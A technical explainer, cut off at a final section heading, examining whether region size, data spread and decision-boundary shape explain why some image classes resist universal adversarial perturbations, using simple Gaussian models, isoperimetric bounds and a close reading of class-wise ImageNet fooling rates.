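# Why some classes resist universal adversarial perturbations: region size, data spread and decision-boundary shape

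## Universal perturbations and the conjecture about class geometry

A universal adversarial perturbation, or universal perturbation, is a fixed, size-limited pattern that changes a classifier's prediction on most inputs it is added to. For an image classifier, the pattern is an image with a faint texture that people can barely see over a photograph. An attacker can compute it once, in advance, and then add it to any input.

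The same universal perturbation, applied to the same model, may change the label of most pictures of one kind of object and hardly any pictures of another. One proposed explanation is that the size and shape of the region each class occupies in input space might determine how easily a small push moves its members out.

### How a classifier divides its inputs

A classifier takes an input x, which for an image is a list of d pixel values, and computes a score for each of L classes, f₁(x) to f_L(x). In a neural network, these scores are the logits. The predicted label, c(x), is the class with the largest score. The decision region of class i is the set of inputs that the classifier labels i. The decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. Between classes i and j, it lies where fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x) and no other class scores higher.

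If an input consists of only two numbers, every possible input is a point on a sheet of paper. With three classes, we can colour each point blue, red or green according to the label the network gives it. The coloured patches are the decision regions, and the lines between them are the boundary. The real examples are dots on the sheet, most of them on a patch of their own colour. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, contains three drawings of this kind. In the simplest, each colour fills a clean patch. In the next, the blue patch has a hole. In the last, blue has two pieces and a hole, and the red and green patches have odd bulges where the network fitted outliers in its training data.

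The margin of an example is the shortest distance from its dot to a patch of another colour. Where the boundary is smooth, the shortest path meets it at a right angle. A real image classifier has the same geometry, but in many thousands of dimensions instead of two.

The sheet stands for input space, the space of raw pixels. A network transforms its input layer by layer, and the activations at any layer are the coordinates of a different space, called a feature space. The layer of interest is often the last one before the logits. If h is that layer's activation vector, the logits are Wh + b for some matrix W and vector b, so every decision region in this space has flat sides. The regions also have no finite size, as Zou et al. (2018) showed for popular architectures. When h has more coordinates than there are classes, W sends some directions to zero, and a point can move along them forever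 without changing its logits. The share of feature space a class takes up therefore has no meaning until we specify a probability measure, a rule for how much each part of the space counts.

### One pattern for all inputs

The discovery of universal perturbations goes back to Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, a paper that appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2017. They required two things of a pattern v:

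‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ, and P( c(x + v) ≠ c(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where x is a random natural image. The first condition limits the size of v. With p = ∞ and ξ = 10, for example, no pixel value may change by more than 10, on a scale where the largest value in a typical image is about 250. The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate, the share of inputs whose predicted class changes. How large a share counts as "most" is a matter of choice, which the parameter δ fixes.

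An ordinary adversarial perturbation is specific to one input x. It is the shortest vector r(x) for which c(x + r(x)) differs from c(x), and its length is the margin of x. On the sheet of paper, each dot has its own arrow to the nearest border. A universal perturbation is a single arrow that the attacker copies onto every dot, and it fools the classifier wherever the copy ends on another colour.

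Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built a universal perturbation by starting from zero and going through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current perturbation failed to fool the network on an image, they added the smallest extra step that would carry that image across the decision boundary. If the total exceeded the size limit, they projected it back within the limit. They repeated the pass until the fooling rate on the set reached its target. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, perturbations with ξ = 10 fooled six networks of the time on between 77.8% and 93.7% of the images. In a test on one of these networks, CaffeNet, that limited the perturbation's overall length instead, the universal perturbation fooled the network on 85% of the images, while random vectors of equal length did so on about 10%.

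### Fooling rates class by class

A fooling rate of 80% over a whole dataset can mean 80% in every class, or 100% in four fifths of the classes and 0% in the rest. The class-wise fooling rate, measured only on inputs from a single class, distinguishes these cases. In *Analysis of Dominant Classes in Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, a study of spoken commands, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020) broke this rate down into tᵢⱼ, the probability that an input of source class i is classified as destination class j after the perturbation is added. The fooling rate for class i is the sum of tᵢⱼ over all j other than i. A class is resistant if its rate is far below the average for the same model and attack.

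Vadillo and colleagues counted only inputs that the model had classified correctly before the attack. This keeps ordinary mistakes out of the count, but it can leave very few inputs in a class that the model classifies poorly. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026), which studies models that label what has changed between images of the same place, warns that a low attack success rate does not establish robustness for a class that is rare or that the model hardly recognised before the attack. Even large benchmarks can have few images per class. ImageNet's validation set has 50, so the measured fooling rate for a class with a true rate of 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

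The choice between one pattern for all inputs and a separate pattern for each class matters more. *A Method for Computing Class-Wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Gupta, Sinha et al., 2019) defines the class-specific version as a vector vᵢ for each class i that changes the label of almost all inputs of that class, with the same size limit for every vector. The attacker has to know an input's class to pick the right pattern, unless the goal is only to stop the model from ever outputting a certain class.

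*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) includes a small example that shows the difference between sharing one perturbation across classes and using a separate one for each. Two equally frequent classes are separated by a straight line. A single perturbation can push points across the line in only one direction, so it fools at most half of the data. If it is long enough, the fooling rate is 100% for one class and zero for the other, although their regions are equally large and the boundary between them is flat. With a separate perturbation for each class, both rates are 100%. A class can therefore resist a shared perturbation solely because of the direction of the push. In real networks, too, a shared perturbation tends to send most of the inputs it fools into one or a few dominant classes.

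*Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared all the types on one large network for microscope images of tissue. A simple classifier on top of the network was 97.37% accurate without an attack.

| Pattern made for | Accuracy on the images used to make it | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| a single image | 0.00% | 95.00% |
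| one class | 1.42% | 29.80% |
| all classes | 14.10% | 12.27% |

The shared pattern did more damage on new images than the class-specific patterns, which is odd because fooling one class is easier. But Wang and colleagues optimised the shared pattern to scramble the network's features and the class-specific ones to raise the final classifier's error, so the table can't separate the effect of the pattern type from that of the attack method. One tissue, smooth muscle, partly resisted the shared pattern. Wang and colleagues attribute this to its even texture, an explanation that doesn't involve decision boundaries.

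### The conjecture and its three claims

The geometric conjecture is that universal perturbations fool a class more easily if it occupies more of feature space or has more intricate decision boundaries, and that compact classes with simple boundaries resist them. It seems to have no single published source. Gupta and colleagues reported that some ImageNet classes are inherently harder to fool, but they did not trace this to the classes' size or shape. The 2016 paper that introduced universal perturbations does contain a hypothesis about large regions, but it concerns the labels that perturbed images receive. Dominant labels might occupy much of image space, so perturbed images would often end up with them. Images that originally belong to such a class could still be hard to fool.

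Two published remarks come closer, but they disagree about whether a simple shape protects a class. Kotyan and Vargas (2022), in *Adversarial robustness assessment*, attacked images one by one on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found birds and cats easier to fool than frogs and trucks. They attributed the vulnerable classes to similar features and hence closer boundaries, and suggested that a simple boundary around a few sharply separated classes might explain the resistant ones. They did not measure any boundaries, and each test used only 100 images, about ten per class. *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks* (2021) used patterns that push a whole source class towards a chosen target. It hypothesised that the region for "airship" is "more like a blob" than the one for "school bus", which lets most airships move together towards other regions. On that reasoning,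 a simple shape makes a class easier to fool with a common pattern.

The conjecture bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The volume claim is that a class with a larger decision region has a higher class-wise fooling rate. Testing it depends on how volume is measured. If volume means the share of natural images that fall in the region, then for an accurate model it is close to the frequency of the class. Every class in ImageNet's balanced validation set would then have a volume of about one thousandth, leaving almost no variation to explain differences in fooling rate. If volume means the share of all possible pixel combinations, nearly all of what is measured is noise that no camera would produce. Under any given measure, a class with a very large region and a low fooling rate would count against the claim, and the lack of a positive correlation over many classes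 would be stronger evidence against it. It is not obvious why the correlation should be positive, since a larger region can also mean more room to move before reaching the edge.

**The spread claim** is that a class whose real examples scatter more widely is easier to fool. A common measure of spread is the average squared distance of the examples from their class mean in feature space. Unlike volume, spread is a property of the data rather than the classifier, so a class can form a tight cluster in the middle of a huge region. The claim is false if tight clusters are as easy to fool as loose ones, and it adds little if spread predicts nothing once the distance to other classes is known. *DAFA* (2024) gives some reason to expect the second outcome. It examined which classes are hard under adversarial training, in which a model trains on perturbed inputs to learn to classify them correctly.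 Classes close to others tended to have lower accuracy, and distance mattered more than the variance of the class. This is only a hint, because accuracy under adversarial training is a different quantity from a universal fooling rate.

**The boundary claim** is that a class with a more intricate boundary is easier to fool. Evidence from real image classifiers makes it unpromising to read "intricate" as having holes or separate pieces, like the regions in the drawings of coloured patches. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) reported that continuous paths inside a region connect images with the same label, and *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers* (2026) examined whether a loop inside a region also bounds a surface inside it. If regions generally come in one piece without such holes, these features cannot distinguish resistant classes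 from vulnerable ones. "Intricate" has three other possible meanings.

"Intricate" may mean curved. A boundary with positive curvature bends towards an example, so a smaller step in that direction crosses it. The 2017 analysis by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues links universal perturbations to directions in which the boundary bends this way for many inputs at once. A boundary that bends away from an example can be just as curved but is harder to reach, so the sign of the curvature matters. This version of the conjecture would be weakened if resistant classes had as much positive curvature as vulnerable ones along the direction of the attack.

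It may also mean that a plane fits the boundary badly. Gupta and colleagues collected points on the boundary between pairs of handwritten digits, fitted a plane to each set and computed R², which is 1 for a perfect fit. R² was at least 0.9 for 38 of 81 boundaries in an ordinary network but for none in an adversarially trained one, where most values were near zero. The network with flatter boundaries was therefore more vulnerable to universal attack, the reverse of what the conjecture would suggest. Yet *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) found more curvature in ordinary image classifiers than in robust ones. The two results may be compatible, since curvature is local and the plane has to fit points gathered around many different images. Both compare whole models, so neither establishes anything about classes within one model.

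Finally, it may mean that a class has many neighbours. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) gives the example of a network that separates dogs from everything else and another that separates dogs, cats and airplanes. In the second, an image can also change label by crossing the boundary between cats and airplanes. Similarly, images in a class that borders on many others have more boundaries to cross, although a shared pattern can push them only across those that lie in its direction. Classes with many neighbours and low fooling rates would be evidence against this version.

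Margin, the distance from a class's examples to the decision boundary, confounds tests of all three versions of the conjecture. A class with a small margin is easy to fool whatever the shape of its boundary, and it may well also have a curved boundary or many neighbours. To isolate the effect of shape, a test has to compare classes with similar margins.

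## What region size and data spread predict in two simple models

When a class has a flat boundary and its inputs follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, its fooling rate has an exact formula, so we can calculate how the rate changes as the region grows or the data spreads out. In two models of this kind, the perturbation is a shift of length e straight across the class's boundary, which is the worst direction for that class. The volume claim fails in both models, and the spread claim holds only for short shifts.

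### Model 1: the size of the region

Suppose each coordinate of an input x is drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For a vector w of length 1 and a threshold a, the class is the set of inputs with w·x < a. This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat surface. Membership depends only on z = w·x, which is also Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the number of dimensions. The class therefore fills a share Φ(a) of the space, where Φ(t) is the probability that z falls below t.

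The shift raises z by e, so the inputs with z between a − e and a leave the class and the others stay. As a share of the class, the inputs that leave are

[Φ(a) − Φ(a − e)] / Φ(a).

For e = 0.5 this gives:

| Share of the space the class fills | Mean margin | Fooling rate | Fooled inputs as a share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% (a = −1) | 0.53 | 58% | 9% |
| 50% (a = 0) | 0.80 | 38% | 19% |
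| 84% (a = 1) | 1.29 | 18% | 15% |

The fooling rate falls as the region grows, which is the opposite of the volume claim. This holds for every e, not just e = 0.5, because the rate equals 1 − Φ(a − e)/Φ(a), and raising a always increases Φ(a − e) by a larger factor than Φ(a).

A larger half-space is harder to fool because its average member is further from the edge, as the second column shows. Its members are also more scattered, with a standard deviation along w that grows from 0.45 in the first row to 0.79 in the last. Size, margin and spread therefore all rise together here. The last column may explain some of the volume claim's appeal. The class that fills half the space loses twice as many inputs as the smallest class because it contains more inputs to begin with, so a raw count of fooled inputs can mislead.

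The table compares each class under its own worst direction. If the classes in the first and last rows were on opposite sides of a single boundary, no shared perturbation could move both in their worst directions.

### Model 2: the spread of the data

The second model starts from the margins themselves. Give each example of a class a signed distance m to the boundary, positive if the classifier gets the example right and negative if it doesn't. Let m be Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, and count only examples with m > 0. A shift of length e towards the boundary reduces every m by e, so it fools the examples with m between 0 and e. The fooling rate is

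P(m ≤ e | m > 0) = [Φ((e − μ)/s) − Φ(−μ/s)] / Φ(μ/s).

Setting s = 1 and μ = a recovers Model 1. Enlarging the region there amounted to raising μ with s fixed. Now hold μ at 2 and change s:

| Standard deviation s | Examples classified correctly before the shift | Fooling rate, e = 1 | Fooling rate, e = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | nearly 100% | 2% | 98% |
| 1 | 98% | 14% | 84% |
| 2 | 84% | 18% | 63% |

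More spread makes the class easier to fool with the short shift and harder to fool with the long one. If we ignore the misclassified examples, the share of the class with m ≤ e is Φ((e − μ)/s), where (e − μ)/s is the distance from the mean margin to the shift length, in standard deviations. Raising s moves this number towards zero and the share towards one half. If the shift is shorter than the mean margin, the share rises from below one half because more examples lie close to the boundary. If the shift is longer, the share falls from above one half because more examples lie too deep inside the region to reach.

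If we leave out the misclassified examples, more spread still always lowers the rate for any shift at least as long as the mean margin. For shorter shifts, more spread first raises the rate and then lowers it. With e = 1, the rate peaks at about 18% near s = 1.75 and falls to 13% at s = 4. At s = 4, the classifier gets 31% of the examples wrong without any attack, and those it gets right have a mean margin of about 4.

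Whether more spread makes a class easier or harder to fool also depends on what we hold fixed as the spread grows, which so far has been the mean margin. If instead the classifier is 98% accurate on every class, whatever its spread, then μ = 2s. A shift of 1 now fools 49% of the class at s = 0.5, 14% at s = 1 and 5% at s = 2, and more spread protects the class against shifts of any length. A theorem in Dohmatob (2018), *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, suggests a similar effect for attacks that tailor the perturbation to each input. If a classifier has error rate err on a class whose natural noise level is σ, its accuracy on that class must start to collapse once perturbations exceed σ√(2 log(1/err)). At a given error rate, doubling the noise level doubles this limit. The theorem gives only an upper limit on robustness, and a real classifier may be far less robust.

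High-dimensional data can produce small values of s without any tuning. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, put two classes in balls of radius 1 and separated them with a plane halfway between the centres. As the dimension grows, almost all points of a ball lie at nearly the same distance from the plane as its centre. For evenly spread points in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, the standard deviation of that distance is about 0.018. Sutton and colleagues proved that, in high enough dimensions, a perturbation that moves one point across the plane with some distance to spare will almost certainly move another point of its class across too.

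When the spread is this small, the fooling rate jumps from near 0% to near 100% as the shift passes the mean margin. For example, if two classes have s = 0.1 and mean margins of 0.8 and 1.2, a shift of 1 towards the boundary fools the classifier on 98% of the first class and 2% of the second. A class can therefore be strongly resistant even if its geometry differs only modestly from its neighbours'.

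### The isoperimetric argument

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) showed that if the data of a class take up enough space, nearly every point of the class lies close to the boundary. The details of this well-known theoretical result fit Model 1 better than the volume claim, which it seems to support at first.

Their simplest case puts all data on the surface of a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, which the classifier divides into regions. Choose a class whose region covers at most half of the surface. Everything outside the region then covers at least half. Now widen this outside set by adding all points within a distance ε of it. An isoperimetric inequality, a relative of the fact that a sphere encloses a given volume with the least surface, sets a minimum for the result: the widened set is at least as large as a half-sphere widened by the same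 ε. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a slightly widened half-sphere covers almost everything. The part it misses is at most

√(π/8) · exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2)

of the surface. An example of the class is safe only if it lies in the part that the widened outside set misses. If the density of the class is nowhere more than V times the uniform density, the safe share of its examples is at most V times this expression.

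A class spread evenly over a tenth of the sphere has V = 10. With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, fewer than two in a million of its examples are safe, whatever the shape of the boundary.

The region must cover at most half of the surface so that the set outside it can be compared with a half-sphere. If the region is larger, the outside set starts out smaller than a half-sphere and the bound no longer follows. At most one class can be that large, so when there are many classes the condition excludes few of them in practice, though any class it excludes is the largest.

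Shafahi and colleagues proved a similar bound for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, which fill a cube instead of a sphere. The tighter version of this bound includes f, the share of the cube that the class's region fills. If the class is spread evenly over its region, the bound reduces to 1 − Φ(a − e)/Φ(a), with Φ(a) = f and e = √(2π)·ε. This is the same formula as Model 1's fooling rate, but here it gives the minimum fooling rate for a region of any shape. The minimum is again higher for smaller regions.

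Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived the same expression for Gaussian inputs as a lower bound, which is exact when the boundary is flat. If all classes are equally large, having more classes therefore means more vulnerability. A step of 0.5 can move at least 63% of a class's inputs across the boundary if the class contains a tenth of all inputs, and at least 83% if it contains a thousandth.

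Shafahi and colleagues' results on spread come closer to the conjecture. Their bounds are strongest when a class has no dense concentrations, and they tested this idea by comparing CIFAR-10 with enlarged images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Both datasets had ten classes and about the same number of dimensions (3,072 and 3,136). Classifiers for the more varied CIFAR-10 images were much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. In Dohmatob's formula, by contrast, noisier classes can be more robust, because the formula fixes the error rate and the boundary must move farther away as the class spreads. Shafahi and colleagues instead fix the space to a cube, where scattering a class leaves more of it near an edge. Their experiment also compares whole datasets that differ in much besides spread, so it is weak evidence about classes within one model.

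These isoperimetric bounds show only that each input has some short step out of the region. That step may point in a different direction for every input, so the bounds do not apply to universal perturbations.

Suppose the class in Model 1 is instead the slab between two parallel planes, with z between −0.67 and 0.67, which fills half the space. Moving each input 0.5 towards its nearer plane takes 72% of them out of the slab. A shared shift of 0.5 takes out only 36%, because it pushes the inputs on one side deeper into the slab. A half-space of equal volume loses 38% either way. Among shapes of that volume, the half-space is the hardest to fool when each input gets its own step, but the slab is slightly harder to fool with a shared shift.

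*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves a volume result for shared shifts, assuming that the region is bounded and the data fill it evenly. If the region is a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, a shift of length e in any direction fools the classifier on at least 1 − exp(−e²d/8) of the class, or 97.8% for e = 0.1 and d = 3,072. For other shapes, at least one direction has a similar guarantee, which depends on e/(2R), where R is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the region. Larger regions have weaker guarantees, as in Model 1. But volume grows as the d-th power of R, so doubling the volume in 3,072 dimensions raises R by about 0.02% and leaves the guarantee almost unchanged.

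### Where real classifiers differ from the models

Both models treat the boundary as a single plane. Experiments by Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, suggest that this is a fair approximation around individual images. For each image, they measured the level of Gaussian noise at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies. If the boundary is flat, it must lie 2.33 standard deviations of that noise away from the image. In several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, the nearest error an attack could find was close to this distance for most test images. An adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors further away than predicted. The test fits a separate plane to each image, so it doesn't show that one plane fits a whole class, as the models require.

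With many classes, a single image has several boundaries around it. Ford and colleagues give the example of a panda photograph that the network sometimes labelled "miniature poodle" under noise. The flat-boundary estimate put the poodle region at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label reached it at 0.189. An attack that could choose any label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024, about eight times closer than the poodle region. Neither model includes a second neighbouring class.

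Curved or broken boundaries can matter even more. Fawzi and colleagues describe two classes that each fill half of a space of Gaussian inputs, alternating like the squares of a checkerboard with cells of side 1. In 100 dimensions, at least 63% of inputs are within 0.01 of the other class, compared with 0.8% when a plane separates the classes. The best shared shift of length 0.01, which moves all 100 coordinates equally, fools about 9% of inputs. So an intricate boundary can make a class much easier to fool at constant volume, consistent with the boundary claim, though a shared perturbation exploits only part of this weakness. The checkerboard is an extreme case, and theorems that use curvature cover more gently curved boundaries.

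Real images aren't Gaussian either. Dohmatob extended the isoperimetric argument to many other distributions, including all those whose log-density curves downwards strongly enough, but nobody knows whether photographs satisfy such conditions. Fawzi and colleagues used a generator, a network that turns Gaussian vectors into images, and compared the perturbations of those vectors that fooled real classifiers with the largest that their bound allows. At the level where a quarter of the images changed label, the perturbations were about 2.4 to 2.6 times smaller than the bound for photographs of house numbers and 4 to 6 times smaller for CIFAR-10. A prediction based only on region volumes and Gaussian inputs would thus considerably overestimate these classifiers' robustness.

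The models assume that the shift points straight at the boundary, which is the assumption that favours the attack most. If the shift makes an angle θ with w, only e·cos θ of its length counts. For a random direction in 3,072 dimensions, the cosine is typically about 0.018, so only about 2% of the length counts. In the two-ball model of Sutton and colleagues, random perturbations rarely changed a label in high dimensions, even when they were 50 times as long as the distance from a ball's centre to the plane.

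Dohmatob and colleagues included alignment in a more general version of Model 2. They proved that, for networks whose gradients change slowly enough, the fooling rate is at least roughly the share of the class with margins below the shift length times a factor that depends on alignment. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, likewise separates how much of the data lies near a boundary from whether a particular attack can move that data across the boundary.

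Poor alignment can cancel the whole effect of region size in Model 1. A shift of 0.5 with a cosine of 0.25 fools only 18% of the class that fills 16% of the space. A shift of the same length that points straight at the boundary fools the same share of the class that fills 84%.

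## ImageNet with a separate perturbation for each class: fooling rates from under 20% to over 80%

If all classes share one perturbation, some may be fooled less often because it suits other classes better. Giving each class its own perturbation removes this cause, so the remaining differences in fooling rate should depend more on the classes themselves. Gupta and colleagues made a perturbation for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, changing no pixel by more than 10 on a scale of 255. On the image classifier VGG-16, the average fooling rate was 46.00%, but 77 classes had rates below 20% and 37 had rates above 80%.

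### One pattern per class from the network's weights

The method treats the network as if it were linear. In a linear classifier, the score of class i is wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where the vector wᵢ holds one weight for each pixel value, and the boundary between two classes is flat. If we measure a perturbation by its largest pixel change, the distance from an input x of class i to the boundary with class j is

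|fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)| / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₁,

the gap between the two scores divided by the sum of the absolute differences between the weights. This distance varies from one input to the next, but the best direction for crossing depends only on the weights. One pattern is therefore the best push towards class j for every image of class i, as in the two models with a flat boundary.

Gupta and colleagues ignored the non-linear functions between a deep network's layers, which leaves a linear classifier with one weight vector per class. Because the nearest other class differs from image to image, they pushed the images in each class towards the average of all the other classes. The calculation takes seconds and needs no images.

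To see what these shortcuts cost, they started from an attack that treats the network as linear only around the image at hand, and added one shortcut at a time:

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (VGG-16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pattern for each image, aimed at the nearest class | 97.47% | 97.45% | 99.43% |
| A pattern for each image, aimed at the average of the other classes | 81.45% | 83.89% | 96.23% |
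| One pattern per class, ignoring the non-linear functions | 87.49% | 51.75% | 46.00% |

On ImageNet, aiming at the average lowers the fooling rate by only 3 percentage points. Replacing the network's gradient at each image with one fixed direction per class lowers it by another 50. A class may therefore have a low fooling rate because the fixed direction suits it badly, rather than because its images are far from the decision boundary.

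The patterns still work much better than random perturbations, which had a fooling rate of 8–10%. But patterns that Gupta and colleagues computed from another network, ResNet-50, fooled VGG-16 on 48.10% of the images, slightly more than VGG-16's own patterns did. *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (2021), which uses one pattern per class to harden networks against universal attacks, reports that a pattern made for one class also fools other classes very effectively. A class that resists its own weight-based pattern might therefore be fooled by a different one, perhaps even one made for another class.

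### More variation than sampling noise can produce

Sampling error is very unlikely to explain the spread in fooling rates across classes. If every class had a true fooling rate of 46%, the rates measured on 50 validation images per class would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A rate below 20% means that the pattern fooled the network on at most 9 of the 50 images. Among 1,000 classes, we would expect 0.03 such cases by chance, but there were 77. A rate above 80% requires at least 41 images, which has a probability of less than one in five million for each class, yet 37 classes reached it.

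We can also use the two counts to estimate how much the true rates vary. If the measured rates roughly follow a bell curve centered on 46%, then 77 classes below 20% imply a standard deviation of about 18 points, and 37 classes above 80% imply about 19. Sampling noise accounts for only about an eighth of this variance, so without it the standard deviation would still be about 17 points.

The rates of individual classes are less certain. A class with a true rate of 25% has about a one in six chance of a measured rate below 20%, so some of the 77 classes are probably a little easier to fool than they appear. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports 732 to 1,300 training images per class. Measuring the rates on those images would reduce the standard error to about 1.6 points for a class with 1,000 images, but the network has already fitted them and may be harder to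 fool on them than on new ones.

### Agreement between two networks

Gupta and colleagues also compared each class's fooling rate on VGG-16 with its rate on ResNet-18, which has a different architecture. The two rates differed by 10.96 percentage points on average. The researchers concluded that some ImageNet classes are inherently harder to misclassify than others.

The 10.96-point difference is much closer to the roughly 8 points expected from measurement error alone than to the roughly 21 points expected if the class rates on the two networks were unrelated. The 8-point figure is the average difference between two independent measurements of the same 46% rate, each with a standard error of 7 points. The 21-point figure assumes that the rates on both networks vary as much as they seem to on VGG-16. Under the bell-curve assumption, the observed difference corresponds to a correlation of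 about 0.7 between the measured rates.

But the two measurements aren't independent, because Gupta and colleagues tested both networks on the same photographs. If the 50 photographs of a class happen to be unusually vulnerable to perturbation, both measured rates will be too high, and the errors will partly cancel when we subtract one rate from the other. Sampling noise should then produce a difference of less than 8 points.

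How much less depends on how similarly the networks respond to individual photographs. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) measured this for ordinary classification errors in *Trivial or impossible*, using an error consistency score that is 0 when two networks share no more errors than chance would produce and 1 when they err on exactly the same images. On ImageNet the score was around 0.7, and changing the architecture lowered it hardly more than small random variations in the graphics hardware did. If fooling by a perturbation were equally consistent within each class, sampling noise alone would produce an average difference of only about 4.4 points, and more of the 10.96 points would come from real differences between the networks.

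Testing two networks on the same 50 photographs of a class can also make their results agree more closely than they would across the whole class. This can't account for most of the agreement here, since sampling noise is a small part of the variation. Testing one network on 25 photographs of each class and the other on the remaining 25 would remove the problem, but it would raise the standard error to 10 points.

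### Low rates in classes that the network barely recognises

Gupta and colleagues count every change of label towards the fooling rate, including a change from one wrong label to another. This matters because networks recognise some ImageNet classes very poorly. Meding and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 whose accuracy ranged from about 10% to 100% across classes. It was most accurate on "earthstar", a fungus, and least accurate on "CRT screen". Velvet, sunglasses and ladles were also near the bottom.

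A class could have a low fooling rate because the network recognises it poorly. If the network gets only 5 of 50 images in a class right, the pattern might change the label of all 5 but affect the other 45 no more than random noise would, changing about 4 of them. The fooling rate would be 9 out of 50, or 18%, and the class would count as one of the most resistant in the dataset even though the attack had changed every correct answer. Poor recognition could also raise the rate, since many misclassified images probably lie close to a boundary and change label easily. Gupta and colleagues did not report accuracy by class, so we can't tell how many of the 77 classes are hard to fool and how many are hard to recognise.

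*On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* contains an extreme case of this problem. Its attacks on six change-detection models were specific to each pair of images, and the success rate was the percentage by which an attack reduced a model's score for a class. On the SECOND dataset, the success rate for water was 0% against HRSCD4 because that model's score for water was already zero. EGMSNet, which could recognise water, lost 99.73% of its score for the class. Water was also rare, appearing in 1.38% of the changes, so the paper's warning about rare or barely recognised classes applies on both counts.

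The same experiments showed no fixed order of vulnerable and resistant classes. Across all six models, roads lost 9–12% of their score in one dataset and 98–100% in another. The order can also change between models on the same data. In a dataset of farmland images, the model HRSCD4 lost 96% of its score for cropland and 82% for buildings, while the model FoBa lost 17% and 85%.

These results come from a different task and type of attack, so they don't contradict the agreement between VGG-16 and ResNet-18. But they are a reason to read "inherently harder" narrowly. Gupta and colleagues compared class rates on two networks using one dataset and one method of attack. A class that resists on both networks may do so because of the particular photographs in ImageNet, or because of the other 999 classes the networks must distinguish it from.

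### Flat boundaries between handwritten digits

Gupta and colleagues examined the shape of decision boundaries only on MNIST, where they fitted planes to the boundaries and found them flatter in an ordinary network than in an adversarially trained one. To find points on a boundary, they perturbed images of one digit towards a second digit and located the point between the original and the perturbed image where the two digits had equal scores.

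They measured the fit by "predicted" R², which usually means that the plane has to predict points left out of the fit. This is a sensible precaution for images with 784 pixels, because a plane in so many dimensions can pass exactly through several hundred points whatever the shape of the boundary. Gupta and colleagues describe the boundaries of the ordinary network as largely linear, although only 38 of 81 reached 0.9. (The paper doesn't explain the number 81. Ten digits form 45 pairs, or 90 if the order matters.)

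Another of their experiments suggests why the network with flatter boundaries was the more vulnerable one, contrary to the boundary claim. They computed a separate perturbation for each test image, extracted the five main directions that these perturbations had in common, and generated random patterns from those directions. The patterns fooled the ordinary network on 36% of images and the adversarially trained one on 1.7%. Along a flat boundary, all images have the same shortest way across, which is ideal for a shared pattern. If the boundary keeps changing direction, a push that takes one image across may move another along the boundary or away from it. (Some curved boundaries also have directions in common, a case that the theory of universal perturbations treats separately.)

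In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) trained ordinary networks further on perturbed images from CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs. This adversarial training moved the decision boundaries further from the images, which by itself makes a network harder to fool. It also made the boundaries flatter around individual images, the opposite of what the plane fits on MNIST would suggest.

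To test whether the flattening mattered, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then trained a CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on curvature and no adversarial images. It classified 36.3% of images correctly under attacks tailored to each image, compared with 0.0% after normal training and 43.7% after adversarial training. This is some of the best evidence that curvature near an image makes a network easier to fool, though the experiment used image-specific attacks and compared whole networks rather than individual classes. In contrast, *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, 2022) found that robust models had more complex boundaries than ordinary ones, with complexity measured from the geometry of neighbouring data points.

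These findings fit together if a robust network's decision boundary is shaped like a cut gemstone, with large, nearly flat faces at many different angles. The boundary would then be nearly flat close to each image, but no single plane would fit all of it, and no single perturbation would push every image in the class across it. Nobody has shown that robust networks have boundaries of this shape.

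The plane fits don't refute the boundary claim. Gupta and colleagues fitted planes on MNIST but found the uneven class rates on ImageNet, and they never compared the flatness of a class's boundaries with its fooling rate on either dataset. Such a comparison would have little statistical power on MNIST, because with ten classes a correlation has to be larger than about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. ImageNet has plenty of classes, but they form 499,500 pairs, so a study would have to choose a few neighbours for each class.

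It would also need a different attack, because weight-based patterns assume a linear network and should work best on classes for which that assumption is nearly true. If weight-based patterns had low fooling rates on classes with intricate boundaries, the cause could be a poor choice of pattern, and a pattern optimised on images of the class might still fool the network on most of them.

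## ImageNet under one shared perturbation: the dominant label and the images that survive

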